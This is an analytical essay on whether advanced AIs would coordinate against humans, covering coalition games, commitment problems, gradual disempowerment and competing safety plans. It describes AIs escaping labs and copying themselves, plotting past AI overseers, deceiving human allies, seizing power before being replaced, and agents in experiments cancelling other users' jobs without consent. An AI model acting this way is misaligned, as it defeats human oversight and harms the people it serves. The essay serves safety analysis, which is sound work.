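Kokotajlo expects the obvious alliance to be one of AIs against humans, because the AIs would all differ from humans in similar ways. He also considers an alliance of humans and all the AIs but one against the remaining AI. If that alliance won, its members would then have to choose their next target. Humans would be getting weaker compared with the AIs, so at some point they would become more of a burden than a help. In a war between AIs, a side that didn't have to protect human lives would also have more freedom in how it fought.

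Hanson accepts that AIs will become powerful but doubts that they will naturally unite against humans. Kokotajlo compared humans to horses, which never joined forces against the people who used them. Hanson replied that horses had not built humans, and that humans had not each started out serving a particular horse. Kokotajlo agrees that building the AIs gives humans a huge advantage, but only if humans use it to give AIs good goals or to limit what AIs can do.

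Some weaker countries did survive by using the rivalry between empires. Ethiopia defeated Italy at Adwa in 1896, partly with rifles it had bought from European powers. Siam stayed independent partly because Britain and France each preferred a buffer between their colonies. Both countries had something that mattered to the rivals, such as an army or a useful position. Kokotajlo's comparison is strong evidence that rivals can cooperate against outsiders, but it doesn't show that they always will.

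### Gradual coordination and AI overseers

Barnett agrees that AIs will get better at coordinating, but he expects this to happen gradually. AIs can't yet combine into a single agent that pursues a compromise between their goals. If they slowly became able to, power would concentrate slowly too, and people could see the danger and pull back. He expects humans to hand over control of the world when AIs are only modestly better at coordinating than people are, which would leave the problem of perfect coordination to our smarter descendants.

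He also thinks the main difficulty is coordination, rather than understanding each other's promises. A group has to share information and time its actions without wasting effort, which gets harder as the group grows.

Barnett expects companies, governments, AIs and mixed groups to compete with one another, much as factions do now, rather than split into one camp of AIs and one of humans. But he thinks AIs could unite over a shared grievance. If the law gave them no rights, they would all have the same reason to revolt, so he would give them rights to remove that reason.

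His point about gradual improvement has two weaknesses. People may notice a danger and still fail to act, as they did for decades with climate change. A takeover also doesn't require perfect coordination. Humans have carried out many successful coups without it, and Kokotajlo thinks AIs with human-level coordination would probably do the same once they were likely to succeed.

Another reply is that the owners of AIs would use other AIs to watch them, because a company wants its AIs to work for it and not for a conspiracy. The company can examine its model's weights, read the model's messages and run any test on it, which a rival's AI usually can't do. Most methods that would help two AIs trust each other would also help their owners inspect them. If AIs plotted by email, for example, an overseer could pretend to be an AI that wanted to join.

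Recruiting others also increases the risk that a conspiracy will be reported. Suppose a plot needs ten AIs, so one AI has to approach nine others, and each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, there is a 61 per cent chance that at least one will report the plot. But if the nine are copies that would all make the same decision, the chance is only 10 per cent. Owners therefore have good reason to use overseers that differ from the AIs they watch and from one another.

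These overseers would also be AIs that a conspirator could try to win over. To give them their own reason to be careful, Arbel and colleagues propose "algorithmic corporations", which humans would own and AIs would run. Each corporation could own property, including computing power, and would pay for any harm it caused. The AIs in charge would watch their subordinates closely, because a disloyal one could spend the corporation's money on its own projects or leave the corporation with a large bill for damages.

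Arbel and colleagues expect that each corporation will eventually consist mostly of AIs with compatible goals. This would make it easier for a court to know whom to punish. It could also help AIs to act together if they ever turned against humans, because they would already be organised into groups with shared aims.

### When humans would be pivotal

A simple game shows how the value of human support depends on the number of AIs and their relative strength. The parties' strengths add up to 100, and any coalition with a combined strength above 50 wins. A party is pivotal if it turns a losing coalition into a winning one by joining.

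If three AIs each have strength 30 and humans have 10, any two AIs together have 60 and win. One AI with human support has only 40. Adding humans never changes the result, so no AI has a reason to offer them anything.

If two AIs each have strength 45 and humans have 10, an AI with human support has 55 and beats the other AI. Any two of the three parties can beat the third, so humans are as pivotal as either AI despite being much weaker.

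The Shapley–Shubik index measures each party's power by how often it turns a losing coalition into a winning one when the parties join one at a time in random order.

| AIs (humans always have 10) | Smallest winning coalitions | How often humans are pivotal |
|---|---|---|
| Three AIs with 30 each | Two AIs | Never |
| Two AIs with 45 each | Any two parties | 1 time in 3 |
| AIs with 40, 30 and 20 | The strongest AI and one other, or the two weaker AIs and humans | 1 time in 12 |
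| Twenty AIs with 4.5 each | Twelve AIs, or nine AIs and humans | 1 time in 7 |

In a world like Yudkowsky's, with twenty AIs, humans with a tenth of the total strength would turn a losing coalition into a winning one more than three times as often as any single AI. So the number of AIs does not by itself exclude humans. His conclusion that humans would be left out holds only if they are far weaker than this or the AIs are unwilling to accept them as partners.

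Small differences in strength can change the results sharply. If two AIs each had 49 percent of the total strength, they would still need humans who had only 2 percent, but an AI with 51 percent would need nobody.

A real war would not be decided by a simple majority. An AI allied with humans would face a close and destructive fight, 55 against 45, while two AIs could attack humans with 90 against 10. But the two AIs would gain only 10 from defeating humans, whereas an AI and humans who defeated the other AI would have 45 to share. An AI would therefore have to weigh the better odds of attacking humans against the larger gain from defeating the other AI.

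The game also leaves out deception. An AI could promise to protect humans, use their support to win and then break its promise. Kokotajlo expects each AI faction to mislead its human supporters and get rid of them once the AIs have settled their own conflict. Humans also might not act as a single party. If half supported each AI, the sides would be tied at 50, and humans could not bargain as a group.

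Winning also changes the next round of bargaining. Suppose two AIs each have 45 units of strength and humans have 10. If one AI and humans defeat the other AI and divide its strength in proportion to their own, the surviving AI has about 82 and humans have about 18, so the AI no longer needs them. Humans would be safer if they kept both AIs in existence and helped whichever was weaker.

With three AIs of strength 30 each, the next round of conflict could instead help humans. If two of the AIs defeated the third and divided its strength equally, they would have 45 each, and each would then need human help against the other. An AI that expected this might treat humans well in advance. But all three AIs might agree to remove humans first, so that none of them could later use human support against the others.

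### Taking over together or separately

Using AIs to restrain one another could stop any single AI from gaining an advantage over everyone else, but it could also let a group of AIs gain one by coordinating. Carlsmith thinks people may need one superintelligent AI to defend against hacking by another, or to supervise one whose actions they can't understand. As AIs take over more of this work, together they could become stronger than everyone who might oppose them.

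The AIs might still be unable to coordinate if they had no private way to communicate. People could also rely partly on defences that aren't AI agents, such as software whose behaviour humans can verify. Carlsmith thinks preventing coordination could be an important defence against AIs that are only somewhat superhuman, but he expects it to be difficult with much more capable ones.

He also describes two kinds of advantage that require no agreement. An AI might escape from a laboratory and copy itself across data centres in one country, while another AI does the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. If enough AIs do this, humans could lose control even if the AIs are fighting one another.

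| Type of advantage | How humans would lose power | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI takes over without help from other AIs | Keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single AI |
| Coordination | Several AIs take over together | Relying less on AI agents for defence, and keeping them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Several AIs seek power separately within a short time | Little besides making the AIs unwilling to try, since they don't need to communicate |
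| Long-term correlation | Several AIs seek power separately over a longer time | Stopping each attempt before the next one |

Carlsmith thinks that without coordinating, AIs are unlikely to all act at the same moment, but they might act within days of one another. A war or natural disaster could give many of them an opportunity at once. One AI's open rebellion could also lead others to join. They might want a share of the gains if it succeeded, or fear that people would control them all more tightly if it failed.

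One reader objected that almost any public event could serve as a signal for AIs that had been waiting to act. The objection is most plausible for copies of one model, which would tend to recognise the same opportunity. Their owner could not remove this danger by cutting off all communication between them.

Arguments that AIs would not all ally with each other are only partly reassuring. Even if Yudkowsky were wrong that twenty superintelligences would cooperate with each other but not with humans, humans could still lose power to AIs that had made no deal among themselves.

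### How groups of AI agents behaved in experiments

Experiments with models from 2026 found groups that worked together badly even when they had good reason to cooperate. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight coders running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between patient safety and saving money.

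Teams running on Claude Mythos Preview wrote programs that caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent's did. For Claude Opus 4.7 the difference was 36 points, and for the two least capable of the five models it was 5 points or less. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. The results therefore don't show whether teams get safer or less safe as models improve.

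The sepsis teams did badly mostly because no agent took responsibility for the whole program. Each coder kept to its own part. Teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did and were less likely to fix the problems they found. These differences accounted for about 84 per cent of the single agents' advantage in safety. Asking the agents to review one another's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and put one coder in charge of safety, with permission to change any file.

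The agents in these teams shared a goal and had no reason to deceive anyone. Their failures resemble those of bystanders who each expect someone else to call an ambulance, so they are poor evidence of whether AIs would conspire. But the failures show that a group of well-behaved AIs can cause harm that one of them alone would have prevented.

Agents that serve different people are closer to Barnett's picture of AIs with separate interests. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), between four and sixteen researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. One Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. When each researcher had a separate agent, the group achieved 30 per cent if the agents could send messages and 7 per cent if they couldn't.

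As groups of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents were more aggressive, stopping or cutting back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 agents never did this, but in a separate test with shared meals and bookings, they made unsupported claims about people in 58 per cent of runs, according to an AI judge. Agents that behaved in these ways would be unreliable partners in any alliance, whether or not it included humans.

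It would be risky to count on this clumsiness to keep stronger AIs from cooperating. Companies lose money when their agents can't work together, so they will try to fix the problem, and some fixes are simple. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent and told it to rank the jobs by value, groups of four and eight did better than a single agent that served everyone. The agents also weren't trying to gain power, so we can't tell from the experiments how well they would cooperate to get it.

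Paliskara and colleagues also tested cutting off messages between AIs, in a simulation of a fully booked clinic where each urgent patient had a separate agent. Opus 5 agents that couldn't message one another found suitable appointments in 81 per cent of cases, compared with 70 per cent for those that could. All the agents could read and write shared patient notes, so even those that couldn't send messages could pass on information.

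## Whether agreements last while AI grows stronger

Any bargain between humans and AIs reflects how strong each side is when they make it. AI is improving quickly, so a world could begin with factions of similar strength and end with a large gap between them. Humans might then hold an agreement that the AI no longer has any reason to keep.

### The commitment problem

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* shows that two sides can go to war even when they agree about who would win. A side that will be stronger later can't bind itself now to keep its word, and the other side knows this. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

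Suppose humans and an AI have a prize worth 1 to divide today and another worth 1 tomorrow. If they fight today, the winner takes both. A war reduces the humans' payoff by 0.2 and the AI's by 0.1, whoever wins. The AI's chance of winning is 0.1 today but will be 0.95 tomorrow.

If the AI fought tomorrow, it could expect 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 of that day's prize. It won't accept less, so humans can keep at most 0.15.

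| | Humans get | The AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| War today | 0.9 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.6 | 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| The most generous peace the AI would keep | 1 + 0.15 = 1.15 | 0 + 0.85 = 0.85 |
| A deal both would prefer to war | 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 |

Humans do better by attacking today, which might only mean shutting the AI down. The deal in the last row would be better for both sides, but it would require the AI to accept 0.25 tomorrow, when it could get 0.85 by fighting.

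This can happen even when neither side is mistaken or unusually greedy. Fearon stresses that the declining side fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, and that it may not expect an attack. In 1914, German leaders were willing to risk a general war partly because Russia's army was growing. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise.

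Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that bargaining breaks down when the amount one side could secure by fighting rises more in a single period than both sides together would save by avoiding war. In the example, the amount the AI could secure rises by 0.75, from 0.1 to 0.85, and a war would waste only 0.3. If the AI's chance of winning tomorrow were 0.5, the amount would rise by 0.3, no more than the war would waste, and humans would have no reason to attack.

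A slower rise might keep the peace only because humans don't look far enough ahead. If we add a third day with its own prize and let the AI's chance of winning go from 0.1 to 0.4 to 0.95, humans who look only one day ahead could get a better deal from peace than from war on each of the first two days. But over all three days, attacking at once is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to them, and peace is worth at most 2.15.

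Some concessions themselves shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more. Giving an AI computing power in a trade, as in Salib and Goldstein's vaccine example, could also help it demand more. Fearon found that if each small concession shifts power only slightly, the rising side can take a little at a time without provoking a war. In Powell's version of the model, if a war would destroy a fifth of everything, a single concession would have to raise the rising side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain. So humans who sold chips in small lots could avoid a war and still end up with almost nothing.

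In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises more hopeful work he did with Alexandre Debs. They argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a state's decision to arm. If rivals can see that decision, the state expects them to attack if it arms, so it doesn't. AI's growth also depends on decisions, such as whether to build a data centre or train a larger model. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* points out that satellites can show how big a data centre is, but not which algorithms it runs. Deterrence would therefore work better against growth from more chips than against growth from better software.

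### An AI that expects to lose its edge

One of Barnett's critics argued that humans with powerful AI to help them might soon learn to build AIs that reliably share their goals. An AI with different goals that was ahead would then suspect that its advantage was temporary, and might hurry to use it. It could have the same worry if it expected a newer model with other goals to replace it.

Suppose the AI's chance of winning is 0.6 today and 0.05 tomorrow, with the same prizes and costs as before. War today is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1 to the AI. Humans could get 0.75 by fighting tomorrow, so they would leave the AI at most 0.25. To persuade the AI to wait, they would have to give it at least 0.85 of today's prize. The critic doubted that anyone could hand over so much power so quickly, and the AI would lose the advantage of surprise during long negotiations.

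Barnett replied that AIs with unusual goals wouldn't form a single group, so none of them would have such an edge. He accepted that sudden shifts in power are a real problem, and found this argument much stronger than the usual ones for a violent takeover. He proposed flexible institutions, which would let AIs with a bad deal press for a better one instead of attempting a coup. The critic replied that if AIs came to own over 95 per cent of all capital within a few years, giving them a say in politics might mean abandoning the principle of one person, one vote.

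This danger is greatest when the gap is moderate, because an AI far ahead of humans and all its rivals could safely wait, and a weak one would have no advantage to use.

### Kokotajlo's Atlantis

Hanson expects AIs to arrive gradually, each already working for particular people, which he thinks makes a joint revolt unlikely. Kokotajlo invented a story to test this idea. In the story, European explorers in 1500 find Atlantis, an island empire with the technology of ancient Greece and plenty of coal, oil and gold. Cliffs surround the island, so no army can land without permission. The Atlanteans' religion allows them to use European technology but forbids them to understand how it works or to learn a European language.

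The two peoples trade peacefully. Atlanteans buy European slaves and hire European craftsmen and entrepreneurs. By 1800, Europeans outnumber Atlanteans a hundred to one and run almost the whole economy, including research. Both peoples have modern weapons, but the Europeans are much better at using them.

These Europeans arrived gradually and began as servants, as Hanson expects AIs to. Kokotajlo still finds it very implausible that the Atlanteans would stay in charge, and thinks they should have been worried long before 1800.

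The ban on understanding is the best part of the comparison, because humans might never be able to follow the research of far more capable AIs, whereas colonised peoples could in principle learn their conquerors' methods and catch up. The cliffs also fit, since people decide whether to put an AI to work.

The Europeans themselves match AIs less well. They arrive as adults with their own families and loyalties, and they speak languages no Atlantean understands, whereas AI developers can shape a model's goals, test it before release and replace it if it misbehaves. Some of the Europeans are also slaves, which gives them a grievance that Barnett would try to prevent in AIs by giving them legal rights.

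Hawaii is a real case with some of the same features. In the nineteenth century, foreigners served as ministers to its kings and built up its sugar industry. In 1893 a group of mostly American and European residents overthrew Queen Liliuokalani while American marines were ashore in Honolulu. Foreigners' decades of service in the government hadn't prevented this, although the plotters could also count on sympathy from the much stronger United States. In Thailand, by contrast, families of Chinese descent came to own much of the country's business without taking over the state.

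If AI arrives gradually, humans have time to notice a disloyal one, and owners who depend on an AI have a reason to look for signs of disloyalty. Both protections require owners who can judge the AI's work. Hanson's points therefore answer Kokotajlo well while AIs are somewhat better than people, but not once their owners understand as little as the Atlanteans do.

### Losing influence without a takeover

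*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI ever tried to seize power.

People now influence institutions partly by voting, choosing what to buy, and doing work that institutions need. In the United States, pay for labour is about 60 per cent of GDP, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, which gave them reasons to provide schools and extend political rights. A state that got its revenue from taxes on AI companies would have much less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

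Humans can lose influence to AIs without anyone intending it. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that lets AIs decide faster. People stop training for jobs they expect AIs to take, which makes them easier to replace. Companies that profit from automation can use their profits to influence politics and culture, so governments find it harder to protect human jobs.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, but they make a shrinking share of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. Neither outcome requires anyone to break an agreement. As in the three-day example, humans who look only a little way ahead may not choose to fight on any day.

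Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in such scenarios people hardly resist and feedback only increases the danger. Jedlička expects beliefs about AI to have large effects of their own, just as customers who wrongly think a bank is failing can ruin it by withdrawing their money. The greatest disruption might come from people's expectation of very advanced AI, before it arrives.

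Jedlička is probably right that many people would resist. If they resisted because they expected to be weaker later, this would be Fearon's problem inside a single country. But strikes work only while employers need workers, so resistance would have to come early. Kulveit and colleagues think people might not notice what was happening, or might fail to coordinate to stop it. Growing prosperity could hide the shift in power, and pressures in the economy, politics and culture would reinforce one another.

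### Competition among AIs that care about humans

Millidge argues that even if developers built AIs that cared about people, those AIs might gradually be replaced by others that spend nothing on humans and so have more resources for their own growth. AIs' values may also change as they learn from one another, and Millidge thinks almost any random change would make them care less about what humans want.

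How quickly a selfish AI outgrows one that cares for humans depends on how much growth the caring AI gives up. Suppose one AI reinvests everything and doubles in size each year, while another gives a tenth of its growth to humans and so grows by 90 per cent. If they start out equal, the selfish AI is 13 times as large after 50 years. If the other had given up only 1 per cent of its growth, the selfish AI would be less than 1.3 times as large. An AI that left Earth its sunlight would give up less than half a billionth of the Sun's energy, so it could do that for millions of years without falling noticeably behind.

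Competition therefore seriously threatens expensive forms of care, such as giving humans a large share of all income, but threatens human survival much less. It would be more dangerous if a tiny lead decided who got something permanently. Millidge thinks this could happen in space, where an AI that had settled a distant region would be very hard to dislodge.

### Whether a lawful decline would be a disaster

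Barnett objects to treating every loss of relative power as a catastrophe. Commenting on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), he distinguished a world in which humans live well on less than 1 per cent of income from one in which AIs keep them poor and oppressed. His moral objection is mainly to AIs that seize power suddenly, by unlawful or violent means. He minds much less if they gain it gradually through trade and legal rights.

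Barnett's example is the aristocracy, which lost influence during the Industrial Revolution. Individual aristocrats didn't necessarily live worse, and most other people ended up living better. He adds that AIs may also matter morally, and compares them to children, whom most people are glad to see grow up and pursue their own goals.

In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Ian Turner asked what "lawfully" would mean once humans had also lost influence over law and force. Barnett answered that every individual is already helpless against the rest of society, yet few live in fear of it, because the law protects them.

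This fairly describes individuals, but most individuals belong to groups with some influence over the law, and humans as a whole would not. An aristocrat who lost his rents could become a banker, but humans may have no new role to move into. Part of the disagreement is moral, since Kulveit and colleagues would count it as an enormous loss if humans lived comfortably but could no longer direct resources to their own ends. The rest is about whether humans could keep a 1 per cent share once they had no power to defend it.

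### What might keep agreements in force

Barnett relies mainly on legal continuity, because he expects AIs to keep much of the law they inherit from humans. His critics reply that AIs could exploit humans within the law or persuade them to change it. Legal continuity may also be harder to maintain if AIs think much faster than humans. Hanson has pointed out that if human minds ran on computers, a typical one might live through a thousand years in one calendar year, and few legal systems have lasted that long. Barnett doubts that thinking speed matters that much. He sees little evidence that faster economic growth has made wars more frequent, and more capable models have sometimes been slower than the ones they replaced.

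Existing law could keep protecting human property even if AIs became far more capable than humans, as long as several AIs were closely matched and their own property depended on the same courts and records. That protection would end once the AIs could exclude humans from the legal system without putting their own property at risk, or once one AI was so far ahead of the others that it no longer needed courts.

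Barnett's argument from precedent depends more on an AI's lead over other AIs than on its lead over humans. An AI that can stop rivals from appearing and train its successors to share its goals has no reason to fear being overtaken.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren Millidge, 2024) argues that humans who owned capital and lived on the work of AIs would still not stay in control, even with lasting peace and secure property. Landowners held most of the capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution, but they lost their dominance because the new wealth came from factories and railways. Many industrialists began with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so outsiders had little chance to buy in. Landlords also knew what a field would yield but not what a factory would earn, so they couldn't set rents high enough to capture the profit. If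 AIs understood their businesses better than human investors did, they could likewise keep part of the gains and build up their own capital.

Small losses in each round of growth can greatly reduce human owners' share of the economy. Suppose each round is so large that earlier wealth hardly counts, and human owners capture 99 per cent of the gains on what they own. Their share falls to half after 69 rounds. If they capture only half the gains, it falls below 1 per cent after seven. They could still get richer. If the economy grew a thousandfold while their share fell from 100 to 1 per cent, they would have ten times as much as before. Millidge expects human living standards to rise during this period, and thinks humans may keep political power on Earth for longer than economic power.

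The history supports only part of this argument. British landowners also lost some of their power through politics rather than poor investments, because Parliament taxed large estates and gave more people the vote.

Even a fairly small capability gap would stop ownership from giving humans control. Shareholders already find it hard to overrule managers who know the business better, and they would find it much harder if the managers were AIs whose decisions they couldn't understand. Humans could keep receiving income from what they own at a much larger gap, as long as someone strong enough to enforce their property rights was willing to do so.

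Millidge would prevent AIs from copying themselves, trading and supporting themselves independently, but would allow AI agents that follow human instructions. This conflicts with the proposal by Barnett, Salib and Goldstein to give AIs the right to earn and own things. That right may give an AI a reason to keep the peace, but it also lets the AI build up wealth that humans don't control.

Deals made early work best if the AI does its part first. For example, it could admit that its goals differ from its developer's, in return for money or computing power later. Humans would have to keep their promise while they were still the stronger side, and they would have a reason to, since they would want later AIs to believe them. A company or a few donors could afford to pay an AI with modest wants, but they couldn't credibly offer it a large share of the stars, or legal rights that no later government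 would take away. A deal in which humans help an AI now and it looks after them later has the same flaw as the promise in the two-day example.

A rising power can also make itself safer to deal with by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make similar gains, which gave the rivals less reason to attack. An AI might leave its power supply and chip factories in human hands. With the costs in the two-day example, this would work only if it kept the AI's chance of winning tomorrow at 0.5 or below. It would stop working once the AI could take the factories or build its own.

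An AI that kept its promises because it valued doing so could be trusted however much more capable it became than the other parties. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* similarly suggests that countries build AIs that refuse to help their own governments overpower other countries. People would have to verify that an AI had such values before it became too strong to correct, and the values would have to survive every later change the AI made to itself or its successors.

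## How safety plans fare if the assumed scenario is wrong

Every plan for making advanced AI safe relies on something to restrain the AIs, such as other AIs, a careful developer or a treaty. Which of these could work depends on how large the capability gaps turn out to be, and people have to choose a plan before they know. Four well-known plans are based on different guesses about the gaps, and a plan that suits a world with one dominant AI may be useless or dangerous in a world with many factions, and vice versa.

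### Spreading AI widely

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, wants almost everyone to have access to powerful AI. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (2026), he contrasts this "plural" world with a singleton world, whose safety depends on the most trustworthy developers building a superintelligence first.

Naam's plan assumes the multi-faction scenario, in which AIs are close enough in strength to check one another. Companies would use their AIs to test their rivals' AIs, and people who run websites or power grids would use AI to fix security flaws before attackers found them. In the interview *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), Naam says that several competing laboratories with closed models are much safer than one, and that open-weight models add further protection. He also doubts that AI is a natural monopoly, because people can switch chatbots far more easily than operating systems.

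Naam expects accidents and deliberate misuse, as with earlier technologies. A reader, Rod Deyo, objected that diversity isn't always good and asked people to imagine "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons". The objection is strongest where one attacker can do more harm than many defenders can prevent. If a thousand groups each had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of using AI to start a pandemic, the chance that at least one did so in a given year would be 63 per cent. So even in the multi-faction scenario, the plan needs defences that keep up with attacks. The plan also does little about the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which can happen without any AI seizing power.

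The plan to spread AI widely so that AIs can check one another could fail in two ways if there is a large intelligence gap. If one AI were far ahead of the others, everyone else's weaker AIs couldn't check it. If many AIs were far ahead of humanity, spreading them would increase the number of AIs that could each destroy humanity.

Naam would change his mind if he believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, defines superintelligence similarly, as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. So Naam and the two authors largely disagree about whether such an AI is coming. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so Naam's plan would be safe only if developers recognised a dangerous model before releasing it.

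Naam puts the burden of proof on people who think AI is too dangerous to spread. He argues that the fear of runaway AI rests on thought experiments, while the fear of concentrated power rests on more than a century of history. That history is good evidence about what people do with too much power, but much weaker evidence about AIs far more capable than people, because every dictator in it had ordinary human abilities and needed human helpers.

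### Whether many AIs are safer than one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who developed the Lag-Attack-Defence model, also argue that humans should hope no AI shuts out its rivals. In their example, each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, meaning that it shares humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 10 per cent chance that the winner is aligned. If many AIs survive, about a tenth of them will be advocates for humans. Those AIs wouldn't need to be a majority to have influence, because they could join coalitions, as small states often do.

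Whether this is better for humans depends on how many aligned AIs they need. Suppose there are twenty equally strong AIs, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being aligned.

| Aligned AIs needed | Chance that at least this many are aligned |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 4% |
| 11 (a majority) | About 1 in 1.4 million |

If each AI has an independent 10 per cent chance of being aligned, humans have a 10 per cent chance of surviving under a single dominant AI. Twenty AIs would be safer than one if four aligned AIs were enough to protect humans, but more dangerous if five were needed. Larger numbers make the outcome more certain, but not necessarily better. Among a million AIs, almost exactly a tenth would be aligned, so humans would almost certainly survive if they needed only a twentieth of the AIs on their side, but almost certainly not if they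 needed a fifth.

A minority of AIs that care about people is most likely to be enough to protect humans if the AIs bargain. Yudkowsky expects twenty superintelligences to leave humans out of their deals because humans can't judge which promises the AIs will keep. But if two of the twenty cared about people, those two could judge the promises and ask for Earth's safety as part of their share. The other AIs would give up almost nothing by agreeing. If the AIs fought instead, the other eighteen could defeat the two and then do what they liked with humans.

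The argument also assumes that each AI's alignment is independent of the others', although developers train their AIs in similar ways. If a shared training method made all twenty AIs aligned or all of them misaligned, humans would have the same 10 per cent chance as with one AI. If shared and independent results were equally likely, the chance of getting at least two aligned AIs would be 35 per cent, down from 61 per cent with full independence. Cotra warns that the AIs running the American and Chinese militaries could both be badly misaligned. They might then cooperate to disempower both governments, even if their goals differed.

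Humans could also die in wars between AIs that were not hostile to them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that humanity could become a "civilian casualty", and that a single dominant AI might be safer if such wars were likely enough. But if humans had a 61 per cent chance of surviving among many AIs without such wars, a single dominant AI would be safer only if wars had more than an 84 per cent chance of wiping humans out.

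That risk would build up, however. A 2 per cent chance of a fatal war each year becomes an 87 per cent chance over a century. Having many AIs is therefore safer in the long run only if they eventually reach a lasting peace. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call their preference for many AIs tentative, and this cumulative risk is a good reason for caution.

### Keeping any single AI from prevailing

Joe Carlsmith's plan depends on how strong the strongest AI is compared with everyone else. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* discusses the common worry that people must align a superintelligence correctly on the first attempt because they wouldn't survive a failure. When people succeed at something hard on the first attempt, as with the moon landing, they have usually practised under safer conditions. Carlsmith would try to keep the rest of the world strong enough that no AI could take over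 by itself. People could then catch an AI that tried and learn from the failure.

People already rely on something like this with one another. No human could take over the world without other people's help, so humanity has never needed every individual to be trustworthy. Carlsmith asks how much of our comfort comes from such limits and how much from people's good values.

His plan overlaps with Naam's but doesn't require giving everyone powerful AI. Governments could provide advanced models to the people who protect banks, hospitals and power grids without letting anyone download them. Some defences don't need AI. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* cites seL4, the core of an operating system, which gives each program access only to what it needs. Mathematical proofs show that it keeps programs separate, and autonomous systems protected by seL4 withstood attacks in a test by DARPA, the American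 defence research agency.

The plan works best if the lead is small and power stays spread out. Carlsmith accepts that these conditions would be hard to meet if one AI started far ahead or could quickly copy and improve itself. Once that AI could defeat everyone else, human safety would depend entirely on its goals, and people might not know it had become that powerful.

If the strongest AI were only slightly ahead of the other AIs but all of them were far more capable than humans, people would depend on the other AIs to hold it back, and those AIs might join it instead.

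Work on defences would still be useful if Carlsmith's assumption proved wrong. More secure computers would slow an attack, which could give rivals time to protect themselves or people time to cut off the AI's power. Naam's plan would be harder to undo, because powerful models would already be widely distributed.

### One careful project

People who expect the first superintelligence to dominate the world often want a single careful project to build it. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues against this plan but also gives reasons for it. A central authority could stop people from using AI to make biological weapons and end the constant danger that another AI will attempt a takeover. The United States might also use its current advantage to make Enlightenment values permanent before China catches up.

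The plan's main attraction in the intelligence-gap scenario is that a project with no close rivals could study its AI for years before making it more powerful. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein fix each AI's chance of being aligned at one in ten. If the extra study raised that chance to 70 per cent, one AI would be safer than twenty AIs with a one-in-ten chance each, even if humans needed only two of the twenty on their side.

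A project can take its time only if its lead is large enough. With a lead like Anthropic's public one in November 2026, a developer could delay for only about three months before its rival caught up. A government could merge the laboratories in its own country, but it couldn't make foreign ones wait.

A single project would have weaknesses even without rivals. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that fewer people would look for faults in the AI, so it might deceive its makers more easily. An accident or a successful attack at one site could be catastrophic. The prospect of enormous power would also draw ruthless people to compete for control of the project.

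In the multi-faction scenario, the project would spend heavily on an AI that would not end up dominating anyone. The project might also scare rivals into attacking first.

Kokotajlo hopes to prevent a race and to stop any single group from choosing everyone's future. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in September 2025, he favoured international agreements enforced by checks on computer hardware, and democratic processes to decide what values superintelligent AIs should have. He gave humanity a 25 to 30 per cent chance of achieving this. Democratic processes would make the choice of values fairer, but developers would still have to know how to give an AI those values.

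### People who use a dominant AI to seize power

A project could succeed at alignment and still produce a dictatorship. *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* describes a scenario in which DARPA builds the first superintelligence and the head of the training programme decides to seize power. An AI that obeyed this person could defeat anyone who tried to stop them. The argument applies whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds the AI, because liberal democracy only works if no individual can do too much damage.

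A company could become dominant too. According to *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames* (2026), in The News International, the head of OpenAI described a possible future in which one company could shut out every competitor and "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on.

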